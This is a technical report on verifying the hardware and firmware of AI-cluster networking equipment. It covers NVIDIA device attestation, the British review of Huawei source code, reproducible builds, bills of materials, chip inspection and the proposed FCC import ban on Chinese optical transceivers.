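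NVIDIA offers attestation on its ConnectX-7, -8 and -9 network adapters, its BlueField-3 data processing unit, and NVLink6, the switch chip for its Rubin generation. Most of this coverage is recent, since NVIDIA's *SPDM over MCTP DSP0275 1.0* (January 2025) lists only ConnectX-7 and BlueField-3.

### One check, step by step

The device and the verifier communicate through the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard set of messages with which a component proves its identity and reports its firmware. The industry association DMTF maintains SPDM, which became an international standard with ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026). On a ConnectX adapter, a check goes as follows:

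1. When the adapter starts, each layer of its code measures the next layer before running it. Measuring code means calculating its hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters even one bit of the code.
2. The verifier creates a nonce, a random number that it has never used before, and sends it to the adapter with a request for the measurements.
3. The adapter signs the measurements and the nonce together with a private key, and returns them. It also supplies a chain of certificates for that key.
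4. The verifier follows the certificates up to NVIDIA's root certificate, which it already has. It then uses the public key in the lowest certificate to check the signature on the report.
5. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values, which are the measurements that genuine firmware should produce.

The adapter has to measure code before running it because malicious firmware already running could report a false hash. *Attestation of System Components v1.1* (Palmer, Edery et al., 2023) sets out requirements for this process on behalf of the Open Compute Project (OCP), where companies share designs for data-centre hardware. Under these requirements, unchangeable code must measure the first piece of changeable code, which then measures the next piece, and so on.

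If a device combines several measurements in one register, it updates the register with the formula

new value = Hash(old value ‖ new measurement)

where ‖ means joining the two values end to end. A program can add to the register but can't return it to an earlier value. Malicious code that starts late therefore cannot erase the record of what ran before it.

NVIDIA's *ConnectX-9 Measurements* lists the values that adapter reports, including version numbers and hashes of the network firmware, the security controller's firmware and four sets of firmware settings. The adapter also reports whether anyone has activated a debug token, which unlocks functions for engineers or customer support. The reference value is for an adapter with no active token, so one left in debug mode would fail the comparison.

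The nonce stops an attacker from resending an old good report, because that report contains the wrong number. Most components have no clock, so DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Architecture White Paper* (2022) recommends that any validity dates in a certificate run from 1970 to the end of 9999. Such a certificate never expires in practice, so if someone steals a device's key, the verifier has to learn about it another way.

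NVIDIA's *API Documentation* describes an online service that gives the current status of a device's certificate. The documentation's sample command turns off verification of the service's reply, so an operator should not copy it unchanged.

The reference values come in a Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM), a file, usually signed, that lists the expected measurements for one or more types of device. NVIDIA's *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM)* says the company follows a draft of the format and may change its files when the final version appears. According to NVIDIA's *SPDM Reference Measurements*, the verifier should ignore any measurement that has no reference value.

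### Checking a whole switch tray

A switch tray contains several computers, and each needs its own report. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* lists five components in a GB200 rack's switch tray that each have a separate security chip to measure them: the BMC, a programmable logic chip, the start-up firmware of the tray's main processor, and the two NVLink switch chips. The BMC collects the five reports and passes them to the verifier.

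A compromised BMC could not forge the other four reports, because it doesn't have the keys. It could withhold them, so the operator should treat a missing report as a failure. It might also forward the verifier's request to another, healthy tray and return that tray's genuine reports. To prevent this, the operator needs an inventory of which certificate belongs to which tray.

Operators can also request reports through the switch's command interface, where the nonce is optional. If the operator leaves it out, the BMC creates one, and a compromised BMC could instead return an old report with its old nonce. The operator should therefore always supply a new nonce.

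In an NVLink switch tray, a standard security chip called a TPM, connected to the main processor, records measurements of some start-up settings and the programs that load the NVOS operating system. NVIDIA does not list the rest of NVOS among the measured parts. The intruders in Cisco's switches used stolen credentials and a program that ran only in memory. The same methods on an NVLink switch would probably leave all these measurements unchanged.

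### Where the signing key comes from

A ConnectX-8 has a chain of six certificates, according to NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Certificates*. The top three come with the device's firmware image. NVIDIA adds the fourth during manufacture and stores it in write-protected memory. The adapter generates the last two each time it starts, and they disappear when it loses power. The private key for the sixth certificate signs the measurements. NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Certificates* describes the same arrangement.

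The two temporary certificates also contain hashes. The fifth has a hash of the hardware configuration and of the first changeable firmware, and the sixth has a hash of the firmware that runs during normal operation. This follows a method called DICE, in which a device derives its attestation key from a secret of its own and from its firmware:

attestation key = f(device secret, hash of firmware)

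If someone alters the firmware, the adapter generates a different key, and the certificate for that key contains the hash of the altered firmware. The malicious firmware cannot use the old key because the device never recreates it.

Attestation only works if the device's secret stays private. A device can generate the secret itself, or the factory can generate it and load it into the device. Palmer and colleagues recommend generating it in the device, because loading it from outside exposes it to theft. They add that manufacturers often prefer the factory method, which is faster and allows better tests of randomness. Someone who kept a copy of the secret could later sign false reports in the device's name. Under the OCP requirements, the manufacturer must state which method it used, so a buyer can ask.

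Operators can add their own certificates to a ConnectX-8 or BlueField-3, for example to mark the devices they own. These certificates would not protect against a copied key, because SPDM uses the same key pair for every certificate chain on a device. The separate security chips in the switch tray accept only NVIDIA's certificates, according to NVIDIA's *eRoT (External Root of Trust)* (2026).

### The root of trust and Caliptra

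A device's root of trust is the hardware and unchangeable code that make the initial measurement and protect the secret. An attacker who controls it can produce a valid report for any firmware. DMTF warns that a compromise of the code on which SPDM depends is undetectable, and leaves manufacturers to protect that code. In 2025 researchers published physical attacks that extracted attestation keys from some processors, so a valid report is weaker evidence if an attacker may have handled the hardware.

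Buyers usually cannot inspect the root of trust because it is part of a proprietary chip. Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust. Microsoft says it founded the project in 2022 with AMD, Google and NVIDIA. The CHIPS Alliance, an industry group for open chip design, now runs it with OCP.

CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) describes Caliptra as a block of circuits that manufacturers can build into their data-centre chips, such as processors, GPUs and the controllers of solid-state drives. The circuit design and firmware are public. Anyone can contribute, but the four founding companies decide major technical questions by a three-quarters vote. The CHIPS Alliance keeps the design small so that many manufacturers can use the same one.

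A public design lets outside researchers look for mistakes such as those in Supermicro's signature check, and every manufacturer can use the same fix. However, a buyer can't tell from the public files whether the finished chip matches them. Caliptra also doesn't make the rest of the chip's firmware public.

There are only general claims about how widely companies use Caliptra. After its launch, SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* predicted that Microsoft and Google would require it in all the computing, networking and storage controller chips they buy for their data centres. Microsoft, which has an interest in the project's success, reports "broad adoption" since version 1.0. ABI Research's *How Open-Source Frameworks Are Quietly Displacing Proprietary Security IP Blocks* describes cloud companies as increasingly embedding it. Neither Microsoft nor ABI Research gives the share of network chips that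 contain Caliptra.

The CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced version 2.1 of the Caliptra circuit design in October 2025. Chips take years to develop, so probably few devices contain this version yet. According to the CHIPS Alliance, the programme of OCP's October 2026 summit included Caliptra sessions with speakers from AMD, Google, Intel, Marvell, Microsoft and NVIDIA. Marvell makes signal processors for optical transceivers, but its participation does not mean that those processors contain Caliptra. NVIDIA's descriptions of the ConnectX-8 and BlueField-3 certificates mention a hardware root of trust but do not name Caliptra.

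### Five attacks on an adapter

#### Altered firmware

If an intruder bypassed an adapter's signature check, as Binarly did with Supermicro's BMCs, and installed altered firmware, attestation would detect it at the next check after the restart, provided the device measures the altered part. The hash of that part would not match the reference value. The root of trust on Supermicro's X13SEM-F checked only the bootloader, and a report limited to the bootloader would have looked normal. NVIDIA's ConnectX-9 also measures the main network firmware and its settings.

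If a device stores its firmware on a separate memory chip, someone might also change the code after the device measures it but before the device runs it. Palmer and colleagues therefore require such a device to check the code on every read.

#### An old version with a known flaw

An old firmware release still has a valid signature. NVIDIA publishes a file of reference values for ConnectX adapters with each official firmware release, so old firmware would match the file published with it. The attestation check detects old firmware only if the operator has removed that file from its list of accepted versions or has set a minimum version.

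The ConnectX-9 reports an ordinary version number, which identifies the release, and a security version number, which normally rises only when a manufacturer wants to rule out older, vulnerable releases. NVIDIA added the minimum security version to the latest edition of its measurement list. This value shows whether rollback protection would stop someone from reinstalling an old release. The reference file does not contain this minimum, so the operator has to decide what value to accept.

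After NVIDIA disclosed the serious ConnectX and BlueField flaws in July 2026, operators could have used such a check to find cards that still ran a vulnerable release. The check would have identified such a card even if it reported a newer version number, unless an attacker had also compromised the code that produces the report.

#### Malicious firmware signed by the maker

An adapter would pass attestation even if NVIDIA had released firmware with a hidden function, or if intruders had altered the firmware during the build, as happened at SolarWinds. NVIDIA would sign the firmware, calculate the reference values from it and publish both, so the check would confirm only that the adapter was running the firmware NVIDIA released. Finding out what the firmware does requires an independent review of its contents.

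Attestation helps if an attacker has stolen only the signing key. The adapter would accept malicious firmware signed with that key, but the firmware's hash would not appear in NVIDIA's reference files. To get past the verifier, the attacker would also have to publish false reference values. Doing this secretly to one customer would be difficult, because the customer could compare its reference file with those of other operators.

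#### A flaw exploited after start-up

An attacker who exploits a flaw in running firmware doesn't need to change the stored copy. The hashes taken at start-up would still be correct, so the adapter would pass attestation. The virtual-function flaw that NVIDIA disclosed on 1 July might have allowed such an attack.

Palmer and colleagues recommend that devices record changes made while they are running, such as loading new firmware without a restart. A manufacturer can build this into its normal update function, but an attacker who exploits a flaw would bypass that function. The attacker might also gain control of the code that signs reports. NVIDIA's certificate descriptions don't make clear how well the adapter protects the signing key from its own running firmware.

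Restarting the adapter would probably remove code that exists only in its working memory, but the attacker could exploit the flaw again. Attestation is most useful here before the attack, to find adapters with vulnerable versions.

#### A hardware change below the root of trust

An extra chip on the circuit board, or a hidden circuit inside the adapter's main chip, would usually not change the firmware, so the root of trust would measure genuine firmware and sign a genuine report.

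The ConnectX-9 reports two hashes of its hardware configuration, one specific to the individual adapter. But NVIDIA leaves both out of the reference file, and a verifier that follows NVIDIA's instructions ignores them. An operator could record the hashes on delivery and check for later changes. This might reveal a setting changed after delivery, but not one changed earlier. It might also miss an added circuit, because the hashed configuration would not necessarily include it.

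Attestation can catch some hardware changes if the manufacturer plans for them. Palmer and colleagues give the example of the firmware's memory chip, which often has a factory serial number. If a device included this number in its measurements, attestation could reveal that the chip had been swapped. A complete counterfeit would also fail attestation because it would lack the genuine device's key.

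### Parts that cannot attest

Transceivers are the largest gap, because the 20,016-GPU cluster could have about six times as many of them as adapters.

| Component | Can it report its firmware by attestation? | Reference values |
|---|---|---|
| ConnectX-7, -8 and -9; BlueField-3 | Yes | NVIDIA's online service |
| NVLink6 switch chip | Yes | Exist, but NVIDIA does not list the chip among those its online service covers |
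| GB200 NVLink switch tray | Yes, through six security chips | One file for each of the tray's three update packages |
| Optical transceivers | The industry standard offers only an optional identity check | None in the standard |
| Active cables and signal repeaters | NVIDIA lists none | None from NVIDIA |

Active copper cables have a chip at each end that strengthens the signal. Signal repeaters, also called retimers, do the same on long connections inside a server. Both can contain firmware. NVIDIA's *SPDM over MCTP DSP0275 1.0* does not list either as a supported device, nor does it list the main chips in NVIDIA's Ethernet and InfiniBand switches. Those switches may still have separate security chips like the ones in the GB200 tray, so a buyer should ask whether they do.

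Attesting a network adapter does not cover the transceiver plugged into it. In OCP's model, a device may pass on messages for an attached device but does not attest that device. To be attested, the transceiver would need its own root of trust and key.

SPDM would allow attestation in transceivers. DMTF's examples of suitable components include some that use I2C, a two-wire connection similar to a transceiver's management channel. But the standard also lets components return unsigned measurements, which may suit a cheap module. An unsigned measurement is hardly better than an ordinary version number, so buyers who want attestation should ask specifically for signed measurements.

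Until such modules exist, an operator that encrypts traffic outside the transceivers gains most from checking the adapters and switches that hold the keys.

### Who supplies the reference values

NVIDIA both issues the certificates and publishes the reference values for its network devices. This is convenient because NVIDIA knows best which firmware it released, but an operator who uses both is relying on a single company. NVIDIA's documentation allows operators to build their own verifiers, so an operator could accept only the hashes of releases that it or an outside laboratory has examined.

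Some reference values are harder to obtain. For ConnectX-7, NVIDIA provides the file with the hashes from the adapter's certificates only on request, according to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. An operator without any reference values can trust a device's first measurements on arrival and check later ones against them. That would reveal later tampering, but not firmware altered before delivery.

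Buyers should also specify the SPDM version. NVIDIA's introduction to attestation refers to version 1.1, while the OCP requirements set a minimum of 1.2. DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025) is version 1.4. The ConnectX-9 documentation mentions version 1.2 and later, so support may vary by device. According to Palmer and colleagues, the commands for retrieving certificates and measurements date from version 1.0, so an older device can still perform the basic check.

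### How often operators check

Attestation has no effect if nobody requests the reports. Palmer and colleagues recommend that devices be able to provide them at any time during normal operation, but this does not require operators to request them. They also let operators decide whether to admit devices that cannot attest. It is unclear how many AI companies check their network devices regularly, or at all.

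The amount of work should not prevent frequent checks. With one adapter per GPU and six reports from each of the 2,502 NVLink switch trays, the large cluster would produce

20,016 + 6 × 2,502 = 35,028 reports

in each round. Hourly checks would amount to about ten reports a second, which a single ordinary server could probably verify. Checking after every restart is more important than a fixed schedule, because altered firmware in storage normally takes effect only when the device restarts. The OCP requirements call for a device to signal such a reset and for the operator's system to repeat the full check.

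Deciding how to respond to a failed check is harder. The operator can repair the device, isolate it, disable it or keep using it with a warning. During an update, the two chips in a switch tray may briefly run different versions, so one could fail the comparison without any attack. If one report in 100,000 failed for a harmless reason, hourly checks would produce about eight false alarms a day. An operator that automatically disconnected every failing device might stop its own training run several times a day. It could instead repeat the check and, if the device failed again, replace it with a spare at the next checkpoint. However, an attacker who already controlled the device could act until then.

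## Independent review of firmware

Attestation can prove that a device runs the firmware its maker released, but someone still has to find out what that firmware does. Britain tried to do this with Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker. For more than a decade, security specialists examined the source code of Huawei products used in British networks. Their published results are probably the best evidence on whether outside review can make a distrusted supplier's equipment acceptable.

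### A review centre that Huawei owned

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Huawei owned and funded the centre, but the British government controlled much of its work. The staff, 38 people at the end of 2018, needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, directed the appointment of senior managers. Its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) approved the list of products to review.

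An Oversight Board has supervised the centre since 2014. According to its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018), the head of the NCSC chaired the Board, a Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from Huawei, the centre, government departments, BT and Vodafone. GCHQ had the final say in any disagreement. The government also paid for a yearly audit by Ernst & Young, which checked whether Huawei's headquarters was influencing the centre and found no major problems.

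The centre aimed to review every relevant product at least once every two years, and completed 39 product reviews in 2018. When it found a flaw, it normally told the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. If a flaw was serious enough to matter nationally, the centre could delay giving Huawei the details while operators protected their networks, as it did in 2019.

### Incomplete code

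A source code review is useful only if the reviewed code produced the software in the network. The centre first tried to confirm this in 2011 and failed. The Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* attributes the failure to a team at Huawei's headquarters, which had been sending only the code for the features that British operators had bought. Huawei promised the complete code in December 2016 and delivered it during 2017. Every new package contained more code than the one it replaced.

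The reviewers had therefore worked with incomplete code for about seven years, and could have missed a hidden function in the code they did not have. The Board had still judged in its *Annual Report 2016* that the arrangements sufficiently mitigated the risks to national security.

Having the complete code did not solve the problem, because Huawei could not reliably build the same software from it twice. Tests on four products from different product lines all found this fault. By the time of the 2018 report, Huawei and the centre had corrected it in one of the four. The Board had also learned that some products contained security-critical software from another company whose support would end in 2020, years before the products were due to be retired. The Board concluded that it could give "only limited assurance" that Britain had sufficiently mitigated the risks.

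### What the reviewers found in 2018

A year later, the Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* found no material progress. No operator could install the one product with a repeatable build, because it depended on versions of other software that the operators did not have. The centre had not finished checking the other three products and, eight years after opening, still could not be confident that the code it reviewed was the code in use.

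The centre traced the problem to Huawei's build process. The computers that built the software contained leftovers from earlier builds. Some compilers, which turn source code into software, could produce different results from the same code. Components with the same version number sometimes had different contents. The centre had reported many of these faults in 2016, but Huawei rejected the findings at the time.

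The reviewers also compared two versions of the software for Huawei's 4G base station. They counted copies of OpenSSL, a widely used open-source library for encrypted connections. OpenSSL often handles data from untrusted sources, so its users need to install security fixes promptly.

| OpenSSL in the base station's code | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Complete copies | 70, from 4 releases | 6, from 2 releases |
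| Partial copies | 304, from 14 releases | 17, from 3 releases |
| Small fragments | From 10 releases | From 10 releases |

Huawei had removed many duplicates, but a developer who fixed a flaw in one copy still had to find and fix the remaining copies. The later version also appeared to contain ten publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006.

In its own rules, Huawei told developers to avoid functions that copy data without checking whether it fits in the space provided, since these can cause buffer overflows. On one circuit board that handled messages from outside, about 11% of the direct calls to memory-copying functions still used the unsafe kind. Some developers had also given an unsafe function the name of a safe one, so a search of the source code for the forbidden name would have missed these cases. The Board suspected that some developers were trying to hide bad practice instead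 of fixing it.

Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years to improve its software development. The Board welcomed the money but said it had seen no detailed plan, and kept its assurance at "limited".

### Whether China was responsible

The NCSC blamed the defects on poor engineering and told the Board that it did not believe they were "a result of Chinese state interference". Huawei (2019) responded that the report confirmed its equipment had no backdoors.

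The report does not support such a broad claim. The NCSC gave its view only on the defects the centre had found, and according to the same report, the centre could not match the code it had reviewed to the installed software. A deliberate flaw can also look exactly like a careless one. An employee hiding a backdoor in this code could have left out a length check, and a reviewer would have found it among several hundred other flaws.

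Who can exploit a flaw matters more to an operator than what caused it. The Board warned that many kinds of attacker with access to the equipment could exploit the defects, although operators' network designs made this harder. As far as the NCSC knew in 2020, nobody had exploited them in Britain.

The review exposed weaknesses in Huawei's equipment but did not make the equipment trustworthy. The Board could give even limited assurance only because the centre's work had left the defects "fairly well understood". The Board considered the centre the best way to manage the risk and saw the discoveries as a sign that the system worked. Huawei's ownership of the centre does not seem to have softened the findings.

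### Why the centre lost much of its role

The technical work improved after 2019. The 2020 report says the centre had matched source code to software for eight product builds. However, Huawei did this as a special project for Britain, and the NCSC doubted that it would last. The Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* again reports eight successful builds and says Huawei had fixed all the flaws the centre reported during 2020, but it found no overall improvement in software quality.

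By then, American sanctions had changed what the centre had to review. In May 2019 the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies named on it. The centre belonged to Huawei's British company, which was also on the list, so it had trouble buying test equipment. Huawei began replacing American components, so reviewers had to spend more time on unfamiliar hardware. When the United States tightened the rules in 2020, the NCSC advised British operators to stop buying some Huawei products because it doubted that it could still provide sufficient assurance. The British government also decided to remove Huawei from the country's 5G networks by the end of 2027.

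In November 2020 the centre moved to a separate company that was not on the Entity List, though Huawei still owned it indirectly. The government has not published an Oversight Board report since 2021. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* repeats a Telegraph story that Nadine Dorries, then culture secretary, decided not to publish. The centre probably still exists. Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei* says work continued in Banbury, and CorpSignals' *Cyber Security Evaluations Limited* shows that the centre's company filed a routine document in December 2025. But outsiders cannot tell whether Huawei kept its promise to make all official releases for British networks matchable from December 2020.

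There is also less new equipment to review. According to BusinessCloud, Huawei's British turnover fell from £1.26 billion in 2019 to £188.2 million in 2024.

### What a similar review would take for an AI cluster

Computer Weekly's *NCSC sees no significant improvement in Huawei's overall security practices* reports the view that other countries could not simply copy the British arrangement. Copying it would be even harder for an AI company, which has no intelligence agency to vet the reviewers and less power than a government to make a supplier hand over its code.

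It would also need many reviews. In 2019 the centre had about 39 staff and completed 42 product reviews, besides other work. A cluster with ten kinds of device, each receiving four firmware versions a year, would need nearly as many, at 40 a year. Reviewing only the changes between versions would save much of the work, and a transceiver should take less work to review than a 5G base station because it has far less code.

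Buyers should insist that all customers receive the same firmware version. In 2019 the centre had to analyse five versions of Huawei's 5G base station for four operators. Customers who share a version can split the cost of a review. A maker would also find it harder to give one customer a malicious version.

Source code review works best against mistakes and against an employee who adds an obvious backdoor. It can miss a backdoor that looks like a mistake, code that the manufacturer withholds, and circuits hidden in a chip. If reviewers can't match the code to the installed firmware, they also miss anything added during the build.

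### Reproducible builds

A reproducible build solves the matching problem. Anyone who starts with the same source code, tools and settings gets exactly the same firmware file, byte for byte. A reviewer can then check a release as follows:

1. The maker supplies the source code, the exact versions of the compiler and libraries, and the build settings.
2. The reviewer builds the firmware on a separate computer.
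3. The reviewer obtains the released file from an operator and sets aside the maker's signature, which only the maker can produce.
4. The reviewer calculates a hash of each file. If the hashes match, the source code produced the release.

Two builds of the same source code can differ because the compiler writes the time or a folder name into the file, or processes the source files in a different order on each computer. Developers have to remove these variations, usually by setting the time and order in advance. Huawei's difficulties came from a much more disordered build process, and in 2019 the NCSC and the centre agreed that redesigning it from scratch would be better than continuing to adjust it for individual products.

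The centre accepted files that were equivalent but not identical if someone could explain the differences. This standard is more practical for old software, but requiring identical files is safer. A reviewer who has to explain thousands of harmless differences could easily overlook a harmful one, and changing a few bytes may be enough to disable a signature check.

Reproducible builds would expose a maker that gives reviewers clean code but ships different code to customers, as well as a build attack like the one on SolarWinds. But the Oversight Board stressed that a match between the reviewed source and the shipped binary "in no way confers an assurance on either engineering quality or security". An operator also needs attestation to confirm that its devices run the file that the reviewer checked.

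### The Open Compute Project's S.A.F.E. programme

Huawei's centre served one country and one supplier. In 2023, OCP started the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.) programme, which lets many customers use the same review.

A manufacturer chooses a security company from OCP's approved list, pays it, and gives it access to the firmware's source code. The reviewers look for flaws, which the manufacturer can fix before the review ends. The manufacturer receives the full report, and OCP publishes a short version that identifies the product, firmware version, reviewer and scope. The short version also lists any unfixed flaws and their severity scores.

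The reviewer signs the short report, which contains a hash of the firmware image. An operator can compare this hash with that of the file it has received. A new release has a different hash, so an old report does not cover it. The link between the report and the file is only as reliable as the reviewer's evidence that the reviewed code produced that file. A reviewer who copied the hash from the manufacturer without building the firmware would face the same uncertainty as the centre in Banbury.

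It is unclear which network adapters, switches or transceivers had a published review by 2026. Before buying, an operator can search OCP's public reports for the exact firmware version it plans to install, since a report on another product from the same manufacturer is not a substitute.

The programme is most useful when a manufacturer wants to find its own mistakes. A competent reviewer might well have noticed the flaw in Supermicro's signature check. Reviewers could also catch a crude backdoor planted by a single employee. But a manufacturer that wanted to deceive its customers could choose a lenient reviewer, limit the scope of the review, or put the malicious code in a later update. S.A.F.E. has no equivalent of GCHQ to decide what the reviewers examine.

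### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the name and version of each component in a product's software or firmware, including open-source libraries. A hardware bill of materials (HBOM) lists the product's chips and other parts and who made them.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a think tank in Washington, wants the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to require both. FDD's comment of 7 August, *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), argues that the FCC cannot judge the risk of the equipment it authorises, because manufacturers do not have to disclose who made every part. Under FDD's proposal, manufacturers would submit the lists when they apply for authorisation and report later changes. The lists would include who made each component, where it was made, and the share of the components' value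 that comes from each place.

FDD mainly wants the lists to help find parts from companies the FCC considers a security risk, but operators could use them too. With an accurate SBOM for each server, an operator could have identified within minutes the servers that contained the vulnerable version of MegaRAC. An HBOM could show whether two brands of transceiver share a signal-processing chip.

The accuracy of a software bill of materials (SBOM) depends on the maker's honesty and record-keeping. Huawei's software contained components with identical version numbers but different contents, and pieces of OpenSSL that Huawei's developers had modified. An SBOM based on Huawei's records would probably have been wrong. Tools that scan finished firmware for known code can find some omissions, though they struggle with modified or encrypted files.

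Bills of materials therefore help against outsiders who exploit known flaws, because operators can find and update the affected devices sooner. They also help buyers avoid components from makers they distrust. But a hostile manufacturer would leave a hidden function off the list, and even an accurate list would not expose a backdoor inside a correctly named component.

### Physical inspection of samples

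An inspector can check a hardware bill of materials (HBOM) by opening a transceiver and comparing its chips with the list, as in a search for hidden radios. X-rays show parts beneath other parts and can leave the module intact. These methods could reveal an extra chip or a programmable chip like the one in FlexSFP, but not a circuit hidden inside a chip that is on the list.

Finding such a circuit requires removing the chip's layers and photographing them with an electron microscope. In 2023, researchers at Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy tested this method. One team made 40 small changes to the design files of four chips, and a second team compared the files with images of the real chips. The second team found 37 of the changes. The three it missed were all in the 28-nanometre chip, which had the smallest features. The signal processors in the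 fastest transceivers are made with much newer processes, so inspecting them would be harder.

The method also depends on trustworthy design files. It could detect a chip factory's secret changes to a customer's design. If the designer had included the malicious circuit, however, the chip would match the files, just as a reproducible build matches malicious source code.

The number of samples depends on how widely the attacker has spread the change. If a maker altered every module, one sample is enough, provided the method can reveal the change. If someone altered only k of N modules, perhaps by intercepting a delivery, a random sample of n modules includes at least one of them with a probability of about

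1 − (1 − n/N)ᵏ

If 10 of the 37,000 modules in the earlier example were altered, a sample of 300 would have only about an 8% chance of including at least one of them. For a 95% chance, the buyer would have to inspect about 9,600 modules. Sampling is therefore a reasonable check on a manufacturer but a weak one against an attacker who tampers with a few devices. The buyer should also choose the samples from its own stock, since a dishonest supplier could send clean ones.

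Inspectors can sometimes check firmware by removing a transceiver's memory chip and reading it directly, which prevents malicious firmware from returning a clean copy. They can then compare the contents with the maker's file or with the reviewer's own build. This does not work if the firmware is stored inside the microcontroller and the maker has locked it against reading, so a buyer who wants this check should negotiate access before ordering.

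## The proposed US import ban on Chinese optical transceivers

The US government is considering a ban on imports of new models of Chinese optical transceivers. This is a blunter approach than inspection, which lets a buyer use equipment from a supplier it does not fully trust. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, was drafting a ban by August 2026 but had not published one by late November, so there was no rule against Chinese transceivers as a group.

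### From the Pentagon's list to a draft ban

In June 2026 the Pentagon added Zhongji Innolight, the world's largest maker of optical transceivers, to its list of alleged Chinese military companies. Innolight disputes the listing. Quinn explains in *China, the FCC, and the Logic of Transceivers* that the listing had little direct effect on AI companies because its restrictions are narrow and bind only the Pentagon.

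Reuters revealed the FCC's draft on 4 August, citing four unnamed people in a report that The Indian Express carried. Officials hoped to put the ban into effect by the end of the year, but the sources warned that the FCC might still change or shelve it. Three of the sources expected the FCC to ban imports of all new transceiver models and then exempt many suppliers from outside China.

On 13 August the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association that represents large cloud companies and optics makers, urged the FCC not to list transceivers or any foreign company that makes them. By 21 September, according to Quinn, no individual cloud company, switch maker or optics company had filed comments about transceivers. A narrower Senate bill of 25 September dealt with sensitive government systems. In November a press report said the FCC's measure was advancing despite industry opposition.

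On 25 November, the law firm Steptoe's *FCC Moves Full Speed Ahead On Covered List* (2026) listed drones and their components, routers, power inverters and advanced robots as the foreign-made products under such bans. The list did not include transceivers, but a ban on them could still come with little warning because FCC staff added earlier categories by public notice.

### How the Covered List works

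The FCC would impose the ban through its Covered List, which names communications equipment and services that the US government considers an unacceptable risk to national security. Most electronic devices need FCC authorisation before anyone can import or sell them in the United States, because they emit radio waves. Transceivers emit them only as a side effect of their fast electronics, but this still gives the FCC authority over them. The FCC cannot authorise equipment on the list, so adding a product effectively bans imports of new models.

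The FCC maintains the list, but according to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026), a national security authority decides what goes on it and the FCC has to carry out that decision. The law allows equipment to be added if it can redirect or read users' data, could let someone disrupt a network remotely, or poses some other unacceptable risk. The government could therefore list transceivers without showing that they can steal data. The FCC notes that recent determinations have also cited dependence on foreign suppliers, a concern that testing a module's firmware could not resolve.

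At first the FCC's Covered List named companies, such as Huawei. Since December 2025 it has also included whole categories of foreign-made products. Quinn explains that the government used the "Buy American" test to define these categories, so they cover anything made outside the United States or without mostly American content. These entries do not mention China, although Morrison Foerster considers it the obvious target. The categories can also change quickly. *FCC Narrows Covered List Restrictions on Foreign Power Inverters* (Casper, 2026) reports that the FCC had narrowed its July restrictions on power inverters by 24 August.

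An FCC authorisation covers a particular model and remains valid after the FCC lists the category, so existing models stay legal. Companies can keep importing and selling that model as long as it stays identical to the one the FCC authorised, according to The Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026). A new version needs a new authorisation, which the FCC would refuse. Cignal AI expects even cost-saving revisions of today's 800-gigabit and 1.6-terabit modules to count as new. If so, a ban would block more modules as their chips went out of production and makers had to replace them, unless the FCC granted exceptions. The FCC has allowed some hardware changes to routers and, in October, to robots in Intel's factories.

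A maker of a listed product can also apply to the Department of War (the Pentagon) or the Department of Homeland Security for a conditional approval, which exempts its products. According to Steptoe, applicants must describe their ownership and supply chain and give a detailed plan for moving production to the United States. The FCC says that by late November 71 companies had received approval and had promised $4.4 billion of investment and 4,700 American jobs. By then, reviews took 24 days on average, down from 40.

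Steptoe's summary of the application does not mention source code or firmware tests. An approval may therefore reveal more about a company's owners and investment plans than about the safety of its firmware.

### Listed companies' chips in other products

A ban on a company's products achieves little if other companies can build its chips into theirs. Three FCC commissioners approved a rule against this on 22 July (FCC, 2026), and it took effect on 13 October. Under the rule, the FCC refuses to authorise a device containing a "logic-bearing hardware component" from a company named on the Covered List if it would have refused the same device made entirely by that company.

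The definition includes any physical component that uses digital techniques and generates timing signals at more than 9,000 pulses a second. Optical transceivers easily qualify, as does nearly every chip in a server, but screws, cases, simple resistors and plain cables do not.

The rule does not stop imports of Innolight's modules, because Innolight is on the Pentagon's list but not the FCC's. It would stop a new module that contained a chip from HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary. On 22 October the FCC blocked a dashboard camera and a wireless video transmitter for this reason. Other manufacturers may find it hard to comply, because there is no complete list of the subsidiaries whose chips trigger the rule. The Legal 500 notes that the list of subsidiaries Huawei filed in 2023 did not include HiSilicon.

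The rule would matter more if the government named Innolight on the Covered List, because a new switch with an Innolight-made optical part soldered inside could then also become ineligible for authorisation. Listing all foreign-made transceivers as a category would not have this effect, because the FCC limited the component rule to companies named on the list. A category ban might also miss some newer switches, which have their optics beside the switch chip instead of in a pluggable module, unless its wording covered such parts.

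The component rule currently leaves out firmware, so firmware from a listed company does not by itself disqualify another company's device. The FCC said that the comments gave too little support for including firmware and that enforcement would be difficult. It is now consulting on a broader rule.

### Why listed equipment still receives updates

The FCC has also let foreign manufacturers keep updating equipment that it lists as a security risk. Under rules from 2025, adding a category to the list would have stopped updates to models already in use. The FCC waived this restriction for foreign-made routers on 23 March 2026, the day it added them to the list. Without the waiver, the restriction would have covered even routers authorised before the listing, according to the FCC notice.

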